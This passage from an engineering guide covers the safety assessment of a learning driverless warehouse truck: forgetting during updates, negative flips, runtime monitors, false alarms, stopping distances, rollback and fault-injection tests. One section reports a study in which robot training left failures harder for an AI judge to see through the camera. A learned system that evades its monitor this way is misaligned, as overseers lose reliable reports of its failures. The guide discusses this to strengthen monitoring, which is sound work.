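| Before the update | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6, false stop | 0.7, reported |
| On sacks only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3, ignored | 0.4, missed |
| On sacks and old images of kneeling pickers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3, ignored | 0.7, reported |

Training on sacks alone lowers $w_1$, the only parameter that affects a sack's score. The kneeling picker's score depends on $w_1$ too, so it drops below the threshold. A real detector has millions of parameters, but its different abilities also depend on the same ones.

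The last row shows *replay*. The developers mix old examples with the new ones, so training has to find parameters that suit both.

Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017 and penalises changes to important parameters. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples, $\theta_i^{*}$ is a parameter's old value, $F_i$ estimates how much the old abilities depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy detector, a strong penalty would keep $w_1$ near 0.6, and the truck would go on stopping for sacks.

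Developers can also leave the old parameters unchanged and add a separate module for each new task. The old abilities stay intact as long as the machine uses the right module. This works for a robot that receives an instruction such as "fold the towel", but the truck would have to identify the object ahead as a sack or a picker before it could choose a module, which is already the detector's task.

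### Forgetting in robots

Most of the robot experiments use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries into a basket. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on ten tasks, one after another. The figures show the average fall in success on earlier tasks, in percentage points, so a negative figure is an improvement.

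| Model and tasks | No countermeasure | Penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, different objects | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| Pi0, longer tasks | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, different objects | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, longer tasks | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

The penalty did very little to reduce forgetting. Replay with 1,000 stored samples per old task, about 20% of the original data, almost eliminated it in three of the four cases. With 100 samples per task, the models lost roughly 10–20 points. Both models had been pretrained on large general datasets. Small models without pretraining lost 13–25 points on average, even with 1,000 samples per task.

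Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks are too alike and may already be in the model's earlier training data. They taught physical robot arms five single-arm tasks in sequence. Without a countermeasure, the final average score was 31.4 out of 100, and the score for hanging up a cup fell to zero. Models that each learned only one task averaged 86.9, while sequential training with replay averaged 97.2.

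When 5% of training batches were replayed from old tasks, scores on those tasks fell by 21 points, but at 20% they rose by 1.5. When Zhu and colleagues then alternated single-arm and two-arm tasks, 20% was no longer enough to protect the two-arm ones, and they had to raise the share to 30% and replay two-arm examples twice as often. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a replay recipe will work for the next update because it worked for the last one.

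By contrast, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *Simple Recipe Works* and found that plain sequential training caused almost no forgetting. On one set of LIBERO tasks, it reached 81.2% success and lost 0.3 points on earlier tasks. The penalty method reached only 66.1% because it also held back new learning. Using separate modules caused no forgetting and reached 79.6%, but did not help with tasks outside the training, where plain training gained 5.6 points.

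The difference probably comes from how the models learned. The models in Hu and colleagues' study learned by trial and reward, and training changed only a small set of added parameters. Forgetting rose significantly when the researchers removed either feature, or the model's broad earlier training. A person detector usually learns from labelled examples, like the models in the experiments where forgetting was severe, so its manufacturer should not count on Hu and colleagues' result.

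### Old tasks under changed conditions

The most worrying result for the truck concerns replay itself. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the Pi0 experiment with replay, then tested the old tasks with different lighting, camera angles, layouts, backgrounds, starting positions, sensor noise and wording. These are the average losses on earlier tasks, again in percentage points:

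| Tasks | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Different positions | 2.6 | 40 |
| Different objects | −0.5 | 48 |
| Different goals | −1.7 | 42 |
| Longer tasks | −3.6 | 16 |

Success under changed conditions started lower and often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. Ruiz and colleagues tested one model with one random seed, so the exact figures could be quite different with another model or seed. But the loss appeared in all four sets of tasks.

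If the truck's manufacturer replays only summer recordings, the new detector may pass every summer test but lose much of its ability to work in dim light. Choosing old images at random does not solve this. If 1% of them show dark coats, a random selection of 2,000 contains only about 20. The manufacturer has to select images by condition, and then test old abilities under conditions that were not in the selection.

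### Forgetting in object detectors

Studies of object detectors usually test whether a model forgets old categories of object as it learns new ones, whereas the truck's detector always looks for people and only the images change. In a standard design, which *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) follows, the model first learns 40 categories and then 40 more in several steps. Forgetting is the gap in performance between this model and one trained on all 80 categories at once.

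*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) is closer, because it trains a drone detector on one set of thermal images after another. It identifies changes in the drones' apparent size as a main cause of forgetting. A manufacturer that retrains the truck's detector for a warehouse with longer aisles, where people look smaller, should therefore retest it on people close up.

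*Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) reports that, in a widely used type of detector, forgetting occurs mainly in the part that classifies objects and hardly at all in the part that locates them. The truck's detector might therefore still draw an accurate box around a kneeling picker but no longer label the picker as a person. A test that measured only box accuracy would miss this.

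*Distillation*, a common way to counter forgetting in object detectors, trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs, including its mistakes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found distillation more competitive for detecting objects than for classifying whole images.

### Negative flips

Average accuracy can rise while an update breaks cases that used to work. Suppose the reference version handles 98% of 10,000 recorded encounters correctly and the new version handles 98.5%:

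| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version right | 9,740 | 60 |
| Reference version wrong | 110 | 90 |

The update corrected 110 failures and turned 60 earlier successes into failures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these 60 cases *negative flips* and counts them as a share of all cases, here 0.6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) instead divides them by the new version's 150 errors, which gives 40%. The second figure is more useful to an assessor because it shows what share of the new version's failures the update introduced.

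A purely statistical comparison would approve this update, because a split as uneven as 110 to 60 would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons if the two versions were equally good. But if the recordings include 300 kneeling pickers and all 60 flips are among them, the new detector misses at least a fifth of the kneeling pickers.

Negative flips are common in image classification. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, replaced a model that knew 500 categories with a larger one that knew 1,000. Error on the old categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, yet 6.14% of the old categories' test images flipped from right to wrong. They then compared ways to reduce the flips:

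| Training method | Error, old categories | Error, all categories | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 22.32% | 26.38% | 6.14% |
| Copy the old model's outputs, with extra weight where it was right | 24.16% | 29.38% | 5.15% |
| Copy the combined outputs of eight new models and the old one | 20.42% | 24.36% | 4.27% |
| Ricci and colleagues' method | 19.23% | 24.95% | 3.79% |

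Copying the old model lowered overall accuracy by three points. The ensemble improved accuracy but required eight extra models. Ricci and colleagues' method trains one extra model and favours the old categories during training, using a setting that developers have to tune for each dataset. None of the methods came close to zero flips.

Protecting one named category may be more realistic. Fujitsu engineers had to update a model for car images without making it worse on a specific class. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) report in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* that they suppressed such losses by changing what the training optimised. For the truck, the protected category could be kneeling people.

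The manufacturer cannot reliably predict which cases will flip, so it has to run them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) supports this for language models. A case can also stay correct but become more fragile. For example, the new detector might still find a picker in the original recording but miss the same picker in a slightly altered copy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts this kind of loss separately.

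*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another option, which is to keep the old model running and combine its output with the new one's. The truck could run both detectors and brake if either detects a person. An update could then never lose a detection that the reference version would have made. But the old detector would still cause all its false stops, so an update meant to stop the truck braking for sacks would achieve nothing. The truck would also need enough computing power to run two detectors without delaying the brakes.

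### Learning from the machine's own behaviour

Updates become riskier when the training data come from the machine's own work. Suppose the truck labels its own images and marks an aisle as empty whenever its detector finds nobody. In a year it has 100,000 encounters with people, 1,000 of them with people in dark coats. The detector misses 100 of those 1,000 and nobody else. The wrong label is given to 0.1% of all encounters but to 10% of those with people in dark coats, and each wrong label trains the next version to miss people in dark coats. A random check of 1,000 encounters would find about one wrong label, while a check of 100 encounters with people in dark coats would find about ten.

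The same mistakes can mislead the planner. Suppose two aisles are equally long and the truck meets one person on each trip. A trip takes 30 seconds, plus 6 seconds if the truck stops for the person. In the bright aisle the truck always stops, so each trip takes 36 seconds. In the dim aisle the detector misses one person in ten, who has to jump aside as the truck drives on, so the average trip takes 35.4 seconds. A planner that learns only from journey times will come to prefer the dim aisle, because trips are faster when the truck fails to stop.

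Robot experiments show similar errors. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied robots that practised and then trained on the attempts that a learned judge had marked as successful. In one round, the judge accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts.

Correct labels do not fully solve the problem. In simulated driving, Huang and colleagues found updates that improved the system's scores on its own evaluation data but made it perform worse in a city absent from that data. Even a perfect judge given only the system's own data would have kept 8 of 15 such updates. A separate test used hidden data from the unfamiliar city to compare the versions before and after each update in the same situations. It accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of the 59 updates that reduced performance.

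Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, repeatedly trained a simulated robot arm on its own successful attempts, with correct labels from the simulator. When they accepted every update, success in one run fell from 58.5% to 7%. Accepting an update only if it did at least as well as its predecessor on fresh test cases kept success 8.4 to 15.5 points higher after six rounds. With a better training method, though, learning from recent experience beat learning from the original model's attempts by 7 to 9 points. Training a model on its own attempts is therefore not always harmful, but someone has to check the result of each round.

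*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) adds a check on skills gained through earlier updates. The truck's manufacturer also needs such a check, because a test list written in January does not include a skill added in March.

Learning can also make the remaining failures harder to notice. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated robot to place a cube in a tray while a fixed AI judge watched through a camera. Its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some failures the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor, and the judge wrongly accepted 31.1% of these failures as successes without training and 50.0% with it. After training, a larger share of these failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera could not show the gap. Undetected failures of this kind still fell from 5.0%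 to 0.9% of all attempts, so the robot was better overall. But a monitor that catches most of the reference detector's misses may catch a smaller share of the new detector's, so the manufacturer has to test the monitor again.

### How far benchmark results apply to a safeguard

Benchmarks mostly measure whether a robot completes its task, not whether it does so safely. In Peng, Wang and colleagues' *MANIGUARD* (2026), 6–21% of successful runs broke a safety rule, for example by spilling or tipping something. Two models with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke the rules.

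The tests are also too small to reveal rare failures. Ruiz and colleagues ran 50 trials per task under training conditions, too few to rule out a loss that would be disastrous in a detector with 100,000 encounters a year. Training on the test situations can also inflate scores. Wang and colleagues estimate that it added 16.8 points to one published model's result, about a fifth of its score.

Most benchmarks divide learning into separate tasks, and the instruction often identifies the task for the model. A machine in use gets no such signal when pickers start wearing winter coats, so methods that store a fixed number of examples per task are harder to apply. Benchmarks with separate tasks may also overstate forgetting. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested industrial inspection models and found less forgetting under gradual changes than with separate tasks. With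 gradual changes in colour or blur, one model that used replay even improved on earlier data.

The experiments are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. They show that an update can destroy an ability without changing average performance, which is enough reason to require a test. When replay prevents this in a robot that stacks bowls, the manufacturer has a good method to try, but the result does not show that the next version of a detector will still find kneeling pickers.

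### What to request for each update

An assessor should ask for a case-by-case comparison of the new version with the reference version, including the four counts in the table above and a list of every negative flip. Each case should be a whole encounter, and "right" should mean that the detector reported the person at the required distance. If that distance is 4 metres, a detector that first reports a picker at 3.2 metres has failed. The manufacturer should also run the reference version twice and compare the results, to show how many cases flip without any update.

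The test cases should come from the sealed recordings and include old situations with altered light and camera angles. If the training data came from the trucks, the assessor should ask who or what labelled the data and request an independent check of the labels in each difficult condition.

In critical scenarios, an update should cause no losses. Before training starts, the manufacturer and the assessor name these scenarios, such as a kneeling picker in dim light or a person stepping out from behind a rack. If the new version fails any of these cases that the reference version handled, the manufacturer may not release it, however much the average has improved. If the reference version fails one too, the problem predates the update, and the trucks should not be running on that version either.

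This rule works well for recordings, where the same model should give practically the same result every time. Physical tests vary more. Suppose there are 40 critical scenarios with 10 runs each, and the detector misses 1 person in 1,000. The chance of at least one miss in the 400 runs is

$$1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$$

so a third of updates at that level would fail. The tester should not repeat the run until it passes. The manufacturer has to find the cause and keep the old version on the trucks in the meantime. Even 400 clean runs rule out only miss rates above about 0.75%, so the zero-tolerance rule comes on top of the statistical test and cannot replace it.

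At three minutes a run, the 400 physical tests take 20 hours. That is manageable four times a year, but not for a detector that retrains itself every night.

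## Handling situations outside the limits

Even a detector that passes every test will eventually encounter a situation that the tests left out. The truck then has to detect the problem and respond in time to reach a *safe state*, one in which it presents an acceptable risk, such as a controlled stop. Afterwards, people have to find the cause and decide when the truck may restart and whether to use its recordings of the event for training.

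| What is outside the limits | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the operating envelope | The light in an aisle falls to 30 lux | Slow down or stop |
| An unfamiliar input inside the operating envelope | A picker wears a silver cold-store suit, which counts as workwear but was not in the training images | Slow down or stop |
| A proposed model change outside the learning envelope | The planner wants to use an aisle that is not on the approved map | Reject the change and keep the old version |

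A rejected model change does not have to stop the truck, because the approved version is still running. The other two events require a response within a fraction of a second.

### How a runtime monitor recognises a problem

The simplest *runtime monitors* check conditions directly, for example by comparing the light sensor's reading with the permitted range. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for each condition, the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event. For the truck's lighting limit, the assumption is that the detector works down to 50 lux. The monitor might read the sensor ten times a second and trigger a stop within 0.1 seconds of a reading below 50 lux, after which the shift supervisor resolves the event.

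Engineers can prove the logic of such a check correct. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) does this for a monitor used with robots that work with people. The monitor computes one of four risk levels and selects an action. Like the proofs for shields and barrier functions, this proof assumes the sensor readings are correct, so it would not help if the truck's light sensor sat under a lamp and read 400 lux in a dark aisle.

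A second method measures how far an input lies from the training data. Software reduces each image to a list of numbers $z$, finds the $k$-th nearest training image $z_{(k)}$, and raises an alarm if

$$\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. This could catch the low sun through the dock door, which the truck has no sensor to measure. But a new yellow forklift may look unfamiliar without causing any error, and the detector can miss a kneeling picker in an image that looks perfectly ordinary.

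Monitors can also use the model's own uncertainty, either by checking for low confidence scores or by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. This can fail in person detection, because a detector that misses someone completely may produce no score for that person.

Finally, a monitor can check for disagreement between the camera and a laser scanner, between two models, or between successive images, as when a person detected in one is missing from the next. This method is better at catching missed people, because one source may detect a person the other missed. It fails when both sources miss the same person, such as someone in a dark coat.

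### Missed alarms and false alarms

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operating limits. The second looked for unusual brightness, colour or detail in the image. The third compared the model's internal signals with those from correct detections. Without a monitor, the model made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 images.

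| Monitor | Share of errors missed | Share of good images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 77% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 80% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, which is a good reason to combine them, but their false alarms also added up when combined. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

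The tests also used deliberately damaged images. With strong blur, the check for unfamiliar images caught every error by rejecting every image, which is the right response to a smeared lens. With heavy noise, the check on the model's behaviour caught only about 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disturbed the signals it relied on.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a laser-based detector on recorded drives. Their monitor follows the detector's internal signals over several frames and estimates whether it is missing a road user ahead. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without one. A version that looked at one frame at a time raised false alarms on 82%. Catching only half of the frames with a miss still meant false alarms on 24% of the others. The detector's own confidence score did worse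 than chance, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain many other objects, some of which the detector detects with high confidence.

The most encouraging result is also the closest to the truck's problem. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor to catch cases where a detector misses people in camera images. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects the image if they do not match. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three standard methods that look for unfamiliar images raised the figure to just 65.1–65.5%. In bad weather, the new monitor raised it only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

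A truck would still fail to detect too many people at these rates. The monitor also learned from the labelled failures of one detector, so a new detector version would probably need a newly trained monitor.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines several of these signals for a car that parks itself. Engineers trace each hazard to its causes, such as fog that hides a pedestrian, and use them to build a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each event depends on the others. As the car drives, the network combines the current weather, road and speed with evidence about the training data, the model's uncertainty and the tests to produce a confidence score. On the truck, such a score could fall when dim light coincides with a polished floor, even if either alone is acceptable.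 The researchers demonstrated the method in a simulator but did not measure missed or false alarms, so their work does not show whether it would protect a picker.

### Why most alarms are false

Errors are common in these test sets, but abnormal moments are much rarer in a working warehouse. Suppose 1 moment in 1,000 is abnormal, and a monitor detects 95% of abnormal moments and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal ones. The share of alarms that are right is

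$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. In 100,000 moments, the monitor raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, and misses 5 abnormal moments. If it checks once a second, that comes to about 180 false alarms an hour. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. With the rates that Yatbaz and colleagues measured at 95% detection, only about one alarm in 800 would be right.

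One remedy is to wait for three suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm. If errors on successive images were independent, detection would fall to 86%, but the false-alarm rate would drop to about 0.01% and 87% of alarms would be right. Successive images are not independent, however, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays the alarm, possibly until it is too late for the truck to respond.

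### Why people bypass protection

With fifty alarms for every real problem, staff will be tempted to switch the monitor off. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, from 2020 to 2022. On average, they estimated that people bypass safeguards on 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. Most respondents (63%) said troubleshooting commonly leads to bypassing. The estimate was 33% in companies whose managers tolerated bypassing and 23% elsewhere.

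Only 15% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently bypass sensor-based devices such as light barriers, against 45% for movable guards. DGUV's explanation is that workers generally find sensor-based devices less of a hindrance. A truck that stops 180 times an hour would soon lose that advantage, and somebody would ask a technician to make the monitor less sensitive.

A graded response reduces the temptation to enter a protected zone. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 20 participants entered a robot's protected zone less often when a warning zone surrounded it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that slows to 70% of its normal speed when something enters an outer zone and stops when something enters the inner one. The robot's learned monitor is an uncertified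 research prototype.

The truck could likewise slow to 0.8 metres per second for a doubtful alarm and stop only for a clear one, so that most false alarms would delay it by only a few seconds. But slowing down helps only if the detector still works at a shorter range. If glare has blinded the cameras and the truck has no other sensor, it has to stop.

### How delay uses up distance

The basic formula for the distance between a person and a hazard, which DGUV takes from the standard ISO 13855, is

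$$S = KT + D + Z$$

where $K$ is the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, $T$ is the total time until the hazard stops, $D$ is how far someone can reach through the protected zone, and $Z$ covers measurement errors and the size of the smallest object that the sensor can detect. In DGUV's example of a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds, walking accounts for 48 centimetres, an outstretched arm for 85 and the allowances for 25, a total of 1.58 metres. For vehicles, $Z$ also includes allowances for low ground clearance and weakening brakes.

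For every extra 0.1 seconds that recognition takes, the person can walk another 16 centimetres and the truck, moving at 2 metres per second, travels another 20. The required separation therefore grows by 36 centimetres. At ten images per second, waiting for two more suspicious images adds 72 centimetres.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how long their monitor takes, but they expect the second model to add significant computing time. They suggest checking only some images in a video. If the truck checked every fifth image, it could lose up to 0.4 seconds, which would raise the distance it needs for an approaching person from 7 metres to more than 8.4.

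Even this assumes that people walk. The 2010 edition of the standard did not cover running, jumping or falling (CSA Group, *ISO 13855:2010*). At 4 metres per second, a picker would run 10 metres in the 2.5 seconds the truck takes to stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the right response, but it does not always lead to a safe state. *Fahrerlose mobile Maschinen* (2025), an article from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, warns that a driverless machine can trap someone against a fixed object, and that it or its load can fall on a person.

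| Situation | Problem with an ordinary stop | Better design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised load | Hard braking can tip the truck or throw off the pallet | Very low speed and gentle braking while the forks are up | Stops with the heaviest load at full height |
| Fire exit | The truck blocks the way out | Enter only when there is room to leave on the other side; let staff move the truck without power | A power cut in the doorway, with the time staff need to clear it |
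| Person trapped against a rack | The truck keeps pressing on them | A manual release, or slow reversing under direct human control | Release of a dummy fitted with force sensors |

At 0.3 metres per second, the truck can brake at a gentle 0.3 metres per second squared and still stop within 30 centimetres, including the distance it travels during its usual half-second delay. The assessor needs separate evidence that the load stays on the forks, because ISO (2024) excludes gravity falls from the scope of ISO 13855.

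*Physical AI* (2026) points out that one fault can disable both the normal action and the fallback. For example, a truck in a fire exit has no safe way to leave if glare blinds the camera it needs to reverse out. An assessor should therefore ask which sensors each fallback needs, including the backup controllers and shields that can take over from a learned planner.

### Diagnosis, restart and handover

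*ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites. When its laser sensor detects an obstacle that it may hit, the forklift stops instead of steering around it. After an emergency stop, it stays where it is until an operator tells it to resume.

Before that happens on the truck, somebody has to find out what went wrong. On the morning of the glare, a technician can compare the camera images with the light and scanner readings and check the legally required logs to see which detector was running. The cause might be the sun, a dirty lens or a bad update, and each needs a different remedy. If it is the sun, a blind on the dock door may be enough for that day, and the manufacturer can add the sun's direction to the operating envelope later.

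The person who authorises the restart should confirm that the area is clear, the load is stable and the cause of the stop is gone. The restart button must not override the monitor, so if the glare is still there, the truck stays still. The time between a stop and the restart is also useful evidence, because staff who usually press the button within three seconds are probably not looking at the truck first.

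Handing control to a person takes too long for emergency braking. A truck at full speed would travel 10 metres in the five seconds a supervisor might need to understand an alert. The truck must therefore reach a safe state by itself and signal for help afterwards. DGUV Test requires that the operator can clearly tell when person detection no longer works, but a driverless truck has no operator on board, so the alert has to reach somebody elsewhere.

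To rely on handover, the manufacturer should show that real supervisors notice the alert, understand it and make the right decision, including late in a night shift and without advance notice of the test. It should also show that there are enough supervisors. If ten trucks each need help once an hour for four minutes, one supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If they each need help twice an hour, every hour brings 80 minutes of work and the queue keeps growing.

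The same KAN publication reports that driverless mobile machines still do not detect people adequately, and that safety will depend heavily on organisational measures until the technology is reliable. For the truck, these measures would include training supervisors and keeping people out of some aisles. An assessor therefore has to check them as carefully as the software.

### Rejection, quarantine and rollback

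The manufacturer has more time to respond when a proposed model change falls outside the learning envelope. Each night, a program checks the planner's new settings against the approved map. If it finds an unapproved entry, such as the unlit loading bay, it should reject the whole proposal. Deleting only the loading bay might send every truck down the same narrow aisle, a combination that neither the planner nor an engineer has evaluated.

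*Quarantine* means storing the rejected version and the data behind it where no truck can load them, so that engineers can investigate. If the loading bay appears in the proposals every night, it probably offers a real shortcut, and the warehouse owner may want to light it and have it assessed. A new detector whose reliable range is only 3.9 metres would go into quarantine too.

*Rollback* deals with a version that passed the checks but proves faulty in use. The manufacturer restores an approved version with its own settings, thresholds and monitor, since nobody has tested an old detector with a new threshold. It must also remove the data that caused the planner's mistake, or the planner may learn the same mistake again the next night. The truck should be stationary during the change, and it should not start a shift until it has confirmed which version it is running, because a truck that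 was off the network would otherwise keep using the faulty one.

Restoring an earlier approved version of the planner may not be safe if the warehouse has changed since that version was approved. For example, if the owner has since polished the floor, the earlier planner may choose speeds that are now too high. When no approved version suits the present conditions, the trucks have to stay parked or work under tighter limits.

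### Deciding what to learn from the event

The glare recordings are valuable because the detector has few images like them, but they should not go straight into the training data. The truck's own labels may repeat the detector's mistakes. A supervisor's decision to restart is not a reliable label either, since a person in the recording may have walked away by then.

The manufacturer should keep the recordings separate until someone has labelled them independently, using the scanner data where possible. It can then use some events for training and reserve others for the sealed test set. Even after the detector has been trained on glare, glare stays outside the operating envelope until the manufacturer has tested the new detector in those conditions and deliberately changed the envelope.

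### When the monitor also learns

One response to frequent false alarms is to let the monitor learn which ones to ignore. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes monitors that learn to recognise failures from records of human intervention. This is risky because people's reactions are poor evidence of whether an alarm was correct. If supervisors dismiss 98 out of 100 alarms, a monitor can agree with them 98% of the time by never raising an alarm.

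A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal operation can also adapt to a slow decline and fail to flag it. Suppose dirt on the lens shortens the detector's range by 2 centimetres a day, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the range drops by more than 5 centimetres overnight. After 60 days the range has fallen from 4 metres to 2.8 without an alarm, whereas a check against a fixed minimum range would have detected the decline.

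Learned limits can contain mistakes that are easy to see when someone reads them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used software to refine the operating limits of their parking car from simulation records. Assuming the units are the ones they use elsewhere, one of the resulting rules permits speeds above 56 kilometres per hour in heavy rain when fog limits visibility to 2.6 kilometres or less, but another forbids those speeds in the same rain when visibility is better. An engineer can remove such a rule, but the same mistake inside a neural network would be much harder to find.

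Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors of unusual conditions out of their work on operating envelopes because these would need their own training, safety evidence and even operating envelope. Another check would then have to confirm that the monitor was within its limits, and if that check were learned, it would need checking too. At least one layer of monitoring therefore has to be simple and fixed, such as a minimum light level or a conventional scanner. The manufacturer can improve a learned monitor through batch updates and test each version on past exceptions, but should not let it adjust itself on the truck. If the manufacturer changes the monitor and the detector together, it should test the new pair.

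### Fault-injection tests

An assessor can find out how the truck handles exceptions by causing some, which engineers call *fault injection*. For assistance systems, DGUV Test calls for tests of foreseeable failures, behaviour under faults and misuse, and the indicators that show whether the system is ready. For the truck, such tests could include these:

| Fault | How to cause it | The truck passes if |
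|---|---|---|
| Blind camera | Cover the lens while the truck is moving | It stops within the specified distance and reports the camera |
| Frozen image | Keep repeating an image of an empty aisle | It stops even though each image looks normal |
| Late images | Delay the camera by 0.3 seconds | It slows or stops, because it now needs about 1.1 metres more |
| Stuck light sensor | Hold the reading at 400 lux and dim the aisle | Another check detects the darkness and the truck slows or stops |
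| Failed monitor | Shut down the monitoring program | It stops, because no alarm does not mean no problem |
| Too many alerts | Trigger exceptions on ten trucks at once | Every truck stays safe until somebody responds |
| Forbidden model change | Add a closed aisle to the planner's proposal | It keeps the old version and quarantines the new one |
| Interrupted rollback | Cut the power halfway through | It starts with a complete approved version or not at all |
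| Early restart | Press the button with a dummy still in the way | It does not move |

The tester should trigger faults at difficult moments, such as when a fully loaded machine is turning at the end of a rack, and measure how long the machine takes to stop after each fault. Some tests should combine faults, because the low sun that blinds a camera may also dazzle the supervisor who comes to look. The manufacturer should repeat the relevant tests after every change to the detector or its monitor.

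## Records from systems in service

A fault-injection test covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Trucks in daily use encounter the rest, and they work among people whose habits change as they get used to the machine. Service records can therefore reveal hazards that no test included, but they often contain little about the cause. An assessor of a learning machine needs to know whether learning caused the hazard.

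### What accident records show about robots

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of robot injury claims so far. It identifies 1,076 claims in the files of the state's public insurer, including 64 that involved mobile robots. Each claim describes the accident in one to three sentences. In 55% of cases the researchers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether its power was on. Descriptions this incomplete are unlikely to include which software the robot was running.

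Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they could not calculate injury rates, because they lacked reliable employee counts for some employers. The files also leave out workers who never file a claim and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

Severe accidents are rarer. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 in US reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, most of which broke people's legs or feet. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* counted 41 deaths in 26 years, which is far too few to compare one software version with another.

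Investigations of single accidents are more informative. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a death in 2015 at a water-bottling company in Washington State. A driverless forklift stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors detected an object in its path. Investigators believe that a worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic, without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the sensors' view. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work and the forks came down on him.

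The forklift restarted as its manufacturer had designed it to, and the investigators did not attribute the accident to learning. If a retrained detector had missed the man, a short accident report might have read the same. The truck's assessor can also use the case as a new test scenario, with a dummy kneeling under the forks while someone clears the obstacle that stopped the truck.

A single accident with farm machinery can have several possible causes. In accidents studied by a Danish expert group for occupational accidents, 76% of the machines did not fully comply with the law, and workers were not following the manufacturer's instructions on 65%, so at least 41% of the machines had both problems. If a machine also used a model that changed every night, investigators would have to consider the model in addition to these other possible causes.

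### European accident data

Official European statistics use even broader categories. The European Commission reports that 27.4% of fatal work accidents in the EU in 2022 resulted from losing control of a machine, a tool or transport equipment, which includes accidents with a slipping chainsaw as well as those with a truck that received a faulty software update.

The Machinery Regulation requires member states to send the Commission accident data every five years, sorted by machine category. The European Commission's *Guidance to the Member States for the collection of the data* (2024) also calls for data on serious near misses and the main causes of accidents, so a country could mention a learning fault in its description. But the yearly totals for fatal and serious accidents at work are broken down only by machine category, not by software version.

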